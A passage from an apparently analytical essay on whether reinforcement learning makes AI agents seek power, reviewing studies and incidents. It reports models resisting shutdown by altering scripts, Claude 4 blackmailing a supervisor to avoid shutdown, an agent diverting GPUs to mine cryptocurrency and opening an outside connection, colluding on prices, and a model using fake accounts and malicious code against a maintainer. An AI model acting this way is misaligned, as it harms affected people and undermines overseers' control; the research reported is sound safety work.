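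Such tasks are also short. *Let It Flow* mentions stages of agent training in which attempts last hundreds of seconds, and cites earlier findings that generating attempts takes up roughly 70% of the time in this kind of training. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer short tasks, since the computing time needed for one attempt at a simulated year in business could cover many attempts at repairing a program. As computing gets cheaper and customers want agents for longer jobs, the share of long tasks should grow, and so should the share in which having reserves and allies helps an agent earn reward.

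This account comes from one team, and a fairly careful one, since it also audited its tests for loopholes. A developer that bought thousands of environments from outside suppliers might end up with many that reward hoarding resources without anyone noticing.

### Simulated businesses and games

Long business simulations, by contrast, reward gaining resources and staying in operation. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in 2025, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model begins with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score depends on the money and goods it ends up with. If it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, the run ends.

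Gaining resources is the task in this simulation. A model trained on it would learn to make money when instructed to, which supports a desire for wealth and a habit of following instructions equally. Staying in operation matters less than it appears to from the rules. An agent that left its $500 untouched and sold nothing could pay the daily fee for 250 days, so it would have to make an unwise choice to go bankrupt sooner.

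The version of Vending-Bench with competitors rewards influence over other agents. In early 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had persuaded rival agents running their own machines to raise prices together. This shows that a current model will use other agents to get a better score. But Vending-Bench is a test and isn't known to be used for training, so the model already had this ability. It may have learned it from other tasks or from the many accounts of price-fixing in human writing.

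Earlier evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventures that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The player chooses from a list of actions and scores points for achievements. Pan's team used a language model to label the scenes, including for whether the player gained money, physical power or social influence. Agents trained to score points tended to gain more power and do more harm than agents that chose at random. The team also found that steering agents towards moral behaviour could make them less harmful, usually with some loss of points.

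People wrote these games to entertain, and a character who schemes and gets rich usually makes a better story than one who does neither. The games are therefore a poor sample of training tasks in general, though a fair sample of one kind that a developer might include. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, too, controlling the blocks helped agents earn reward because the rules of the game made the blocks useful. Gaining resources, staying in operation and gaining influence are most likely to be rewarded together in environments with opponents or a plot. If developers use only a few such environments, the habits could still become strong, but an agent would have plenty of clues that it was playing a game.

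### When an agent took computing power that no task required

The ROME team also reported behaviour that its tasks gave the agent no apparent reason to learn. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, and the team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, and the team found that their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency. In another case, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the team's controls.

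*Let It Flow* reports that the instructions asked for none of these actions and that the agent did not need them to complete its tasks. It calls them "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. "Side effects" is easier to defend than "instrumental", because cryptocurrency can't help an agent pass a unit test and this agent had nothing to spend it on. An agent that was only planning how to finish its job would not have used the processors this way.

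A general drive for resources would explain the mining, but so would several more ordinary explanations. The model had presumably been trained on a lot of text about mining before its reinforcement learning began, and a system that makes a huge number of attempts will sometimes do strange things. Training can also reinforce a strange action because it happened during an attempt that passed its tests, though this should average out over many attempts. The team also saw no clear pattern in when the violations occurred, whereas they should have become more common as a run went on if training had been steadily strengthening the behaviour. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent in training can take resources nobody offered it, but only weak evidence that its tasks taught it to do so.

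ROME's containers were less secure than its developers thought, which makes sealed containers less reassuring. The habits an agent could learn depend on what it can actually do, which may differ from the intended abilities that a list of training tasks describes.

The team responded by adding ordinary tasks with tempting but unsafe shortcuts, to discourage this behavior. In one code-editing task, for example, altering protected system files looks like the quickest way to finish. The team then produced examples of the tasks done without the shortcuts, for use in later training. Any developer that responds to incidents like this changes the mix of rewards and penalties, so a count of which tasks reward power-seeking would soon be out of date.

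## Does a habit rewarded on some tasks carry over to others?

If only a fifth of an agent's training tasks reward taking extra resources, whether this matters depends on what the agent does on other tasks. To find out, researchers have to know exactly what training rewarded, then watch the agent on tasks where taking extra resources earns nothing. This is easy with small agents in video games but much harder with language models.

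### Agents that collect useless keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the keys-and-chests experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite. An agent moved through a maze, collecting keys and using up one key for each chest it opened. It was rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the agent was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

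Training gave the agent no reason to stop collecting keys once it had enough. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, an agent that collects every key scores as well as one that stops when it has enough. The two rules lead to different behavior in a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, where the sixth key is worthless, but the agent never saw such a maze in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was also an easier goal to learn than opening chests because it offers more frequent signs of progress.

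Keys are a resource, so an agent that collects more of them than it needs is about as close as small agents come to hoarding. But the habit carried over only to a very similar setting. The game and controls were the same, the test mazes looked very much like the training mazes, and only the proportion of keys to chests had changed. The result is therefore compatible with the view that habits stay tied to their tasks. The experiment shows that training can teach a habit without teaching its limit, which is a weaker finding than a habit spreading to a different kind of task.

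The same team also tested which of two equally rewarded goals an agent would learn. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Going to yellow things and going to lines had earned the same reward throughout training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the learning algorithm. Similarly, the reward for an agent that has learned to reserve machines fits both "keep your options open" and "get the job done", so the reward alone would not determine which goal it learned.

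### How many exceptions it takes

In the game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. They also found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in it.

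Key collecting was harder to correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game on a simple grid. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and they varied the share that had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents kept putting keys first until that share reached about 10%. In a different game, where a mouse had to learn to look for cheese and not for the dish it usually sat on, it was enough to separate the two in 1% of the mazes.

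Training may not correct a habit that is a mistake on only a small share of tasks, because the mistake hardly affects the average score. Suppose an agent that collects every key loses 30% of the points available in a maze with surplus keys. If 1% of the mazes are like that, its average falls by only 0.3%, and training may never correct it. If 10% are, its average falls by 3%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can still count as close to optimal when the share of mazes that reveal the wrong goal is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

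The researchers then tried a training program that finds and repeats the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The most advanced version, which calculated the best score exactly, prevented the mistake at every nonzero share of revealing mazes they tested, down to one in 100,000. On keys and chests, though, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results. An agent rarely does well by luck in a maze with few chests, so the program underestimated how far the agent fell short there.

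These results suggest that the toy model of carry-over was too favourable to the piecemeal argument. In that model, penalising the action on one task in ten did little to stop the shared tendency. In the grid game, about one maze in ten was enough to stop the agent over-collecting, even in mazes it had never seen. The toy agent could not detect when an action was useless, whereas the maze agent can see how many chests are left. An agent repairing programs can often judge whether a job is likely to crash, so it is probably closer to the maze agent. If so, a modest number of tasks on which hoarding wastes effort could limit the habit.

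However, the limit also has to carry over to other tasks. The exceptions in these experiments came from the same game as the test, so they don't show whether it would. An agent that learned on small coding jobs to stop reserving machines might still not know when to stop raising money for a charity.

### A language model and a key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it mazes written out as text and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. On maps with two equally short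 routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. A model unaffected by the key would have collected it about half the time.

Arghal and colleagues did not train the model on these mazes, and they suspect its attraction to keys comes from associations formed in earlier training. But those associations need not come from reinforcement learning, since keys are nearly always worth having in the games and stories that people write about. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem relevant. On the maps with two routes, taking the key added no steps, so it made sense as insurance. The 17% result is stronger evidence, because leaving the shortest route wasted steps, but it also means that the model ignored the key most of the time. Running the same test on a copy saved before reinforcement learning would show how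 much of the attraction that stage added.

### When valuing a means makes an agent more successful

In some circumstances an agent does better if it values a means directly, even though the surplus keys look like a plain mistake. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by separating fitness, the researchers' measure of how well an agent did over its life, from the reward the agent learned from while it was alive. The two usually go together. They searched for the reward function whose agents were fittest across many simulated worlds.

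In one set of worlds, two boxes stood in randomly chosen corners of a six-by-six grid. A closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box, and only eating added to fitness. Open boxes closed again with a probability of 10% at each step. In the most revealing version, an agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The team compared more than 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.5 when it had just eaten and both boxes were open, and 0.3 if only one was. A hungry agent usually received a penalty of −0.05, which shrank to −0.01 when a box was half-open.

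A hungry agent received a reward of 0.04 for opening an empty box, although doing so added nothing to its fitness. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes for half their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning about the boxes then.

Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in worlds with food and water. Eating was again the only source of fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions made being hungry and thirsty worse than being only hungry, again by 0.04. A narrow range of penalties for thirst worked well. Some reward functions made water so attractive that agents drank when they should have been eating, so valuing water too highly did harm even though it was useful in every world.

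This experiment supports one part of the piecemeal argument, because a means that helped in every world came to be valued for its own sake. The boxes' positions changed from world to world, so each agent had to learn them, but food always came from boxes, and the search built that fact into the reward. However, the search tested whole reward functions over whole lifetimes, which is more like evolution than like language model training, where developers fix the reward and training changes the policy. A network might develop something that works like an internal reward for acquiring resources, but Singh's experiment could not show whether it would.

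The advantage also depended on the agents' limited understanding. They learned the value of each action by simple trial and error, and they started out knowing nothing about boxes. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis present well-designed internal rewards as a way to make up for an agent's limits. An agent that could work out that food might later turn up in a box would need no reward for practising. This suggests that the benefit of valuing a means for its own sake should shrink as agents get better at planning, which favours the view that capable AIs will seek power because they see that it is useful.

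### How slight an error can matter

If an agent did value a means for its own sake, the consequences could be out of proportion to the mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with a three-state example. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1, and the terminal goal a large reward M. At each step the agent chooses to move or to stay. The longer version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) contains the proofs and specifies the moves. Moving from the common state takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal, and moving from there always takes it back to the common state.

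Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, spends one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, then starts again. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

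The value of a state, written V*, measures how much better off the best possible agent is for being there, counting what it will earn later. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6, even though it is unpleasant in itself, because the prize is one step away. The terminal goal has a value of about 19.8. Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a mixture of true reward and value:

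r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here r is the true reward and r̂ is the mistaken reward that the agent pursues. The degree of conflation, β, runs from just above 0, when r̂ is nearly correct, to 1, when the agent treats being close to a prize as the prize itself. Rescaling r̂, or adding the same amount to it in every state, does not change which policy is best.

With β at 0.06, staying at the instrumental goal yields 0.94 × (−1) + 0.06 × 18.6, or about 0.18 per step. A full round trip still yields slightly more, so the agent keeps going. With β at 0.07, staying becomes better.

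| β | Mistaken reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Mistaken reward per step for going round | What the agent does | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.186 | Goes round | 0.186 |
| 0.06 | 0.178 | 0.198 | Goes round | 0.186 |
| 0.07 | 0.374 | 0.200 | Stays | −1 |

The switch comes at a β of about 0.061. Just below that, the mistake doesn't change what the agent does, but just above it the agent gets the worst possible result. Theorem 1 shows more generally that an agent that maximises r̂ will end up with an average true reward of −1, however small the minimum set for β, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof assumes that M is greater than 9/β² (900 for a β of 0.1), but the example shows that much smaller prizes can be enough.

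Marklund and colleagues trace the danger to two features of an environment. The agent cannot visit the highly rewarding state often, and it can return as often as it likes to a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. They find both in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. In an earlier experiment by another team, an agent trained on a reward function estimated from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the estimated reward was already high there.

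Human feedback can easily cause this error. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, yet a system that takes choices as a sign of enjoyment will conclude that the person likes them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where those steps lead, and the learning method assumes they are judging only the immediate result, the learned reward will match V* exactly, so β is 1. They also describe how this could keep an AI from shutting down when its overseers want it to. If the learned reward is high for each step towards shutdown, the AI may keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

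The results above concern an agent that perfectly pursues a wrong reward function. In the piecemeal argument, the reward may be correct but the agent learns the wrong motive from it, as the agent in the maze did. A correct reward would penalise an agent for staying at the instrumental goal, so training would soon stop it from doing so. A motive with a β of 0.07 could survive only if the agent never had a chance to stay there during training. This is possible for a coding agent, whose episode ends when it hands in its work, so it can't stay and accumulate machines. The same agent could do so if it ran an office for a year. Theorem 1 therefore gives a reason to worry about a preference for resources too slight to notice during training, provided that a network acquires one.

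### One model at sixteen stages of training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to follow this kind of behaviour through a language model's training. Alparslan and colleagues used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally from problems with answers that a program can check (RLVR). They tested 16 copies, 14 of them from the RLVR stage.

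The test, InstrumentalEval, was a set of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking into computers, copying oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as instrumental.

| Copy of the model | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
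| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a decline. The decline is convincing, since 13 scenarios went from instrumental to non-instrumental between the first copy and the last, only 3 went the other way, and every p-value they report for the drop is 0.03 or lower. The rise during RLVR is much less certain. Most of the increase came from DPO, before RLVR began. From then until step 350, the rate stayed between 34% and 41% except at step 200, which differs from the copy before it by 9 scenarios out of 76.

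The scoring was also least reliable at the peak. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of them at step 200, close to the 50% expected if each judge had labelled half the answers at random. Agreement averaged 69% over all the copies and reached 88% on the final one. The rate for the larger OLMo-3-32B-Think also fell, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning (25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% at the end (13.2–32.9%), but the team tested no copies in between.

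Some of the decline may be due to the test's limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason at greater length, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so a copy from late in training could have run out of space before it reached its plan. The team also checked whether harmful wording in the scenarios explained the trend, by removing the part of the scores that such wording predicted. Every copy's average stayed the same to three decimal places, so the adjustment may have been unable to change the averages.

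The study's larger limitation as a test of the piecemeal argument is that OLMo-3 trained on problems with checkable answers, which seldom reward gathering resources or allies. The argument predicts no increase in power-seeking from such training. The study counts against the broader idea that reinforcement learning makes models more power-seeking whatever the tasks, but it doesn't show what would happen if the tasks rewarded taking extra machines.

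### What a model writes about power

InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes in response to a described situation, which is weak evidence of a drive. One scenario puts the model in charge of a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, and asks for a plan that includes any steps people might not immediately notice. This wording encourages a devious answer, which a model may give out of obedience or as fiction. In another scenario, the model has to report on a delayed project to a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model. If it hides the delay, it is lying to reach the goal it was given, and an agent with no attachment to power would have the same reason to lie.

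A drive for power would show up when power is of no use for the task, and none of these scenarios isolates that case. The model also loses nothing by writing about taking power, whereas an agent that reserves a machine it doesn't need spends time or money. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model that gives fewer answers about appearing aligned may have stopped reasoning that way or only stopped expressing it.

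Earlier comparisons seemed to point the other way. Yufei He and colleagues, who created InstrumentalEval in 2025, found that models trained directly by reinforcement learning gave instrumental answers more often than models trained on human preferences. When told to make money, one model tried to copy itself. But those models came from different developers and differed in many other ways, whereas the OLMo-3 copies differ only in the stage of training at which they were saved.

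In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write many test questions. They found that larger models more often expressed a wish to gain resources, and that more training on human feedback made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid shutdown. Human feedback grades what a model writes, so it can change the wishes a model expresses without changing what it would do, whereas a unit test grades only the code. These findings are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far less capable than later ones and could not act on what they wrote.

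### Resisting shutdown

Tests in which a model can act provide better evidence. The best-known results come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, who began publishing them in 2025 (reviewed in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway, for example by changing the script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

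In 2025 Palisade suggested that agents might interfere with a shutdown script because of reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems. Developers choose problems that have solutions, so an agent that finds a way past a missing file or a broken tool scores more often than one that gives up. Training could therefore reward getting round obstacles more than following instructions, and the agent would treat the shutdown script as another obstacle.

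Under this hypothesis, the habit that carries over is persistence. The model appears to preserve itself in this test only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its remaining problems. Researchers could distinguish persistence from self-preservation by changing the script. If the script locked the folder of problems but left the model running, a persistent model would still work around it, while one that cared only about staying on would have no reason to. If the script shut the model down after the last problem, only the self-preserving model would resist.

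The effect of instructions fits persistence better than self-preservation. When Schlatter's team told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to run the command. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared, even when the team explained that it was going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. That should have given a self-preserving model a stronger reason to resist.

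Unclear instructions do not fully explain why models resisted shutdown. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after the team made it clear that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the work. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal side of stopping AI agents, points to Palisade's further finding that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally outrank anything the user types. If the models had been obeying the highest-ranked instruction, they should have resisted less. They may have given more weight to the user's specific request to finish the problems.

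Thorstad notes that the behavior comes mostly from one model out of thirteen, and that the study covers a single task in which no one could be seriously harmed. The differences between models are also hard to explain with Palisade's hypothesis, because nearly all developers of reasoning models train them on solvable problems. Perhaps some do much more of this training, or do more to teach obedience alongside it, but they don't publish enough for outsiders to compare. The models also date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

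Anthropic's test of Claude 4 is harder to explain as persistence. The model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The idea more likely came from pretraining, since human writing contains many examples of blackmail and learning to work around broken tools wouldn't teach it. Reinforcement learning may still have made the model more willing to act on the idea, but neither Palisade's tests nor Anthropic's compare a model with a copy of itself from before that training.

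### The experiment that would decide the point

To settle whether habits carry over, researchers would need the control of the game experiments and the behaviour of a real language model acting on its own. They could start with several copies of one open model and train them on the same coding jobs, changing only whether a spare machine helps:

| Copy | What training rewards |
|---|---|
| Untrained | No reinforcement learning |
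| Neutral | The agent can reserve spare machines, but the originals never crash, so a spare makes no difference |
| Hoarding | Crashes are common enough that reserving a spare raises the score |
| Hoarding with limits | The same, except that on a tenth of the jobs reserving a spare uses up time the agent needs, and the agent can tell which jobs these are |

They would then give every copy work that is less and less like its training: new coding jobs, then data analysis, then planning a conference, then running the charity's office. As in the test for a general drive described earlier, each job would offer extra resources that the agent knows are useless to it and will lose at the end. The researchers would measure the difference between the hoarding copy and the neutral one in how many of these resources they take. All the copies share the same pretraining, so any tendency to seek resources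 that they learned from human writing should cancel out.

If the hoarding copy took useless resources more often than the neutral copy only on coding jobs, the habit would be tied to coding. If the gap persisted in the charity's office, the habit would have carried over, and the size of the gap at each stage would show how far. If there were no gap anywhere, the hoarding copy would either have learned when a spare is worth having or never have picked up the habit. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers should first confirm that the hoarding copy reserves spares on its training jobs.

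The fourth copy tests a remedy. In the maze game, making about 10% of levels revealing was enough to stop agents from over-collecting keys. If the copy trained with limits also left useless resources alone in the office, developers would have an easy way to prevent carry-over, and the argument would be much weaker for any developer whose tasks include enough cases where collecting more is wasteful. The most worrying result would be that the copy learned to stop on coding jobs but not in the office, because the habit would then have carried over without its limit.

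The same jobs could include harmless chances to put off shutdown after the work is finished and to win over someone who can't help with it. Training rewarded neither, so if the hoarding copy took these chances more often than the neutral copy, rewarding one component of power-seeking would have strengthened the others. That result would be evidence for the shared weight that the toy model had to assume. There is some precedent for it, since teaching a model to cheat can bring out other kinds of misconduct.

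The test would have to be larger than InstrumentalEval. Researchers would need about 430 runs per copy on each kind of job to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in how often a copy takes useless resources, at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to repeat the training several times from different random starting points, because two copies can differ by chance even when they train on the same tasks. An open model the size of OLMo-3 would do for a first attempt. A null result there would be less reassuring about stronger models, which may represent a spare machine and a spare budget as the same sort of thing even if a small model does not. Only the developers of those stronger models can run the experiment on them.

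## Do separately learned habits combine into one pursuit?

Suppose the copy that learned to hoard machines on coding jobs also hoards them in the charity's office, and that other training has taught it to guard its access and win people over there too. The three habits could still be unrelated. Composition would mean that the agent uses them together, for example by reserving a machine to run a backup of itself and flattering a trustee because she approves the bill for that machine.

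An agent could combine separately learned habits by planning, using several of them together as tools when a goal calls for it. Or training could leave it with a single tendency that produces all three behaviours, so that strengthening one strengthens the others. Planning makes an agent better at any job, but only the single tendency would be a general drive. Experiments on reasoning skills give evidence about planning, and experiments on misbehaviour give evidence about the single tendency.

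### Whether learning the parts is enough

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition with skills they had invented. They wrote 25 short functions that each alter a string of letters in a fixed way, such as removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, first learned what each function does. The team then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final string. One copy practised single functions, while another practised applying one function to the result of another. The test problems used functions that both copies had learned in the first stage but neither had practised during reinforcement learning.

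The copy trained on single functions reached about 90% on those, but stayed under 25% on pairs and near zero on chains of three or more. Errors on individual functions can't explain this, because a model that got each function right 90% of the time and could chain them would get about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right. Most of the copy's wrong answers to three-function problems either ignored the chain or misread how the functions were combined.

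The copy that practised pairs got 64% of new pairs right. It also improved on chains longer than any it had practised, from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Practising pairs also helped on a different kind of task, a number puzzle called Countdown in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. A copy that knew the puzzle's basic arithmetic solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included pairs raised it to 35%. A copy that had practised pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

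This model therefore learned almost nothing about joining the parts when it was rewarded only for the parts themselves, but rewarding it for joining some parts taught it to join others. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found much the same with data structures, which programs use to store information. Some copies of the models were trained on single insertions or deletions, and others on whole sequences of steps. In three families of open models, training on single steps gave little or no gain on mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely preserved it on single steps. The difference was greatest on problems that split into branches and later merge. On these problems, the copies trained on single steps made almost no mistakes on the steps, but their accuracy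 on whole problems fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer.

He and colleagues explain this partly by the situations an agent meets in practice. Each step in a sequence starts from whatever the previous one left behind, and an agent that has only practised single steps may never have seen that starting point. The agent with three habits has the same gap. It learned to win people over in negotiations, where it wasn't holding an unexplained machine that someone had to approve.

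### Exceptions, and what they depend on

Models trained on skills separately can sometimes combine them. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity, a moving box or several balls. After training, the model wrote correct programs for 60–70% of problems with certain unseen pairs of complications, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before. In mathematics, by contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still mostly failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because program modules can be merged, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new step of reasoning to connect the two skills.

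Some combinations of power-seeking habits resemble merged modules. An agent can hoard machines and flatter trustees in the same week without working out anything new. To use a machine as a refuge and a trustee to pay for it, the agent also has to notice how one gain could help with the other. Sun's result is therefore stronger evidence that habits will appear side by side than that they will combine.

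Rewarding the combination doesn't always work either. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model arithmetic in a scrambled number system, then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five linked problems. Copies that had already seen worked examples of two-part chains improved a lot, but copies that knew the separate skills and had never seen a chain didn't improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan's result. One possible reason is that their chains were longer than Yuan's, so a model with no training on chains would rarely solve one by luck, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a correct solution until the model produces one.

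A model that can already combine skills to some degree can get much better at it. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning that included two-part problems raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-weight model's from 58% to 78%. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a network from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then produced solutions that the network had rarely found before, even with far more attempts.

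*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), an earlier study of image-generating networks by Maya Okawa and colleagues, explains why an ability to combine skills can appear suddenly. A new combination needs every skill to work at once, so progress on the skills multiplies. If three independent skills are each 30% reliable, all three work together 2.7% of the time. Tripling each skill's reliability to 90% raises that to 73%. A developer who tested for the combination early in training could find almost nothing and then see it appear quickly. In Yuan's experiment, the skills were already reliable and the combination still didn't appear, so for language models the product of the skills' reliabilities looks more like an upper limit, which they approach only with practice at combining.

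Developers of leading AI systems already provide that practice. On a long software job, the agent is rewarded only if it has combined dozens of steps correctly, whatever the steps are. Human writing provides the starting point, since novels and newspapers are full of people who use money to buy safety and friends to get money. So a capable agent can probably combine the three kinds of power even if each was rewarded separately, as in the piecemeal argument. The experiments on skills don't show whether it would do so when no task rewards the combination, because in all of them the model was trying to solve a problem that someone had set.

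### Several kinds of pressure on one software project

In one incident, a capable agent combined methods for a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted.

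The model used the fake accounts to gain influence, apparently to help get the code in, so it was using one kind of pressure to support another rather than just using both. But this happened within a hacking exercise, and nothing in the incident suggests that the model wanted influence over the maintainer for its own sake or was trying to preserve itself. It also didn't have to invent the combination. In 2022, accounts that were probably fake pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, to hand over some control. A contributor who then gained that control planted hidden code in the tool. The plot came to light in 2024, and much has been written publicly about how it worked.

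When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. An agent that knowingly does harm when a task calls for it is dangerous even without a general drive for power. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they suspected a test.

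Researchers could test whether the behavior had a cause beyond the task by giving the model the same access to the project but a job that needs nothing from the maintainer. If it still set up accounts to influence the maintainer, planning for the task could not be the reason.

### One bad habit that brings others with it

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment.

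In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers to a set of test questions before it was trained on risky financial data, and gave them 40.7% of the time afterwards. Pushing the network's internal activity towards honesty cut the rate to between 21% and 24%. If one adjustment reduces many kinds of misbehaviour, they probably have something in common inside the network, as they would if they came from a single tendency.

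Mia Taylor and colleagues found a similar spread from harmless cheating in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, in small jobs such as writing poems and simple functions. According to the forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, the trained models went on to fantasise about setting up dictatorships and to encourage harmful acts. GPT-4.1 also tried to evade shutdown. The training examples had not taught the models to want to rule or to avoid shutdown, which correspond to two components of power-seeking.

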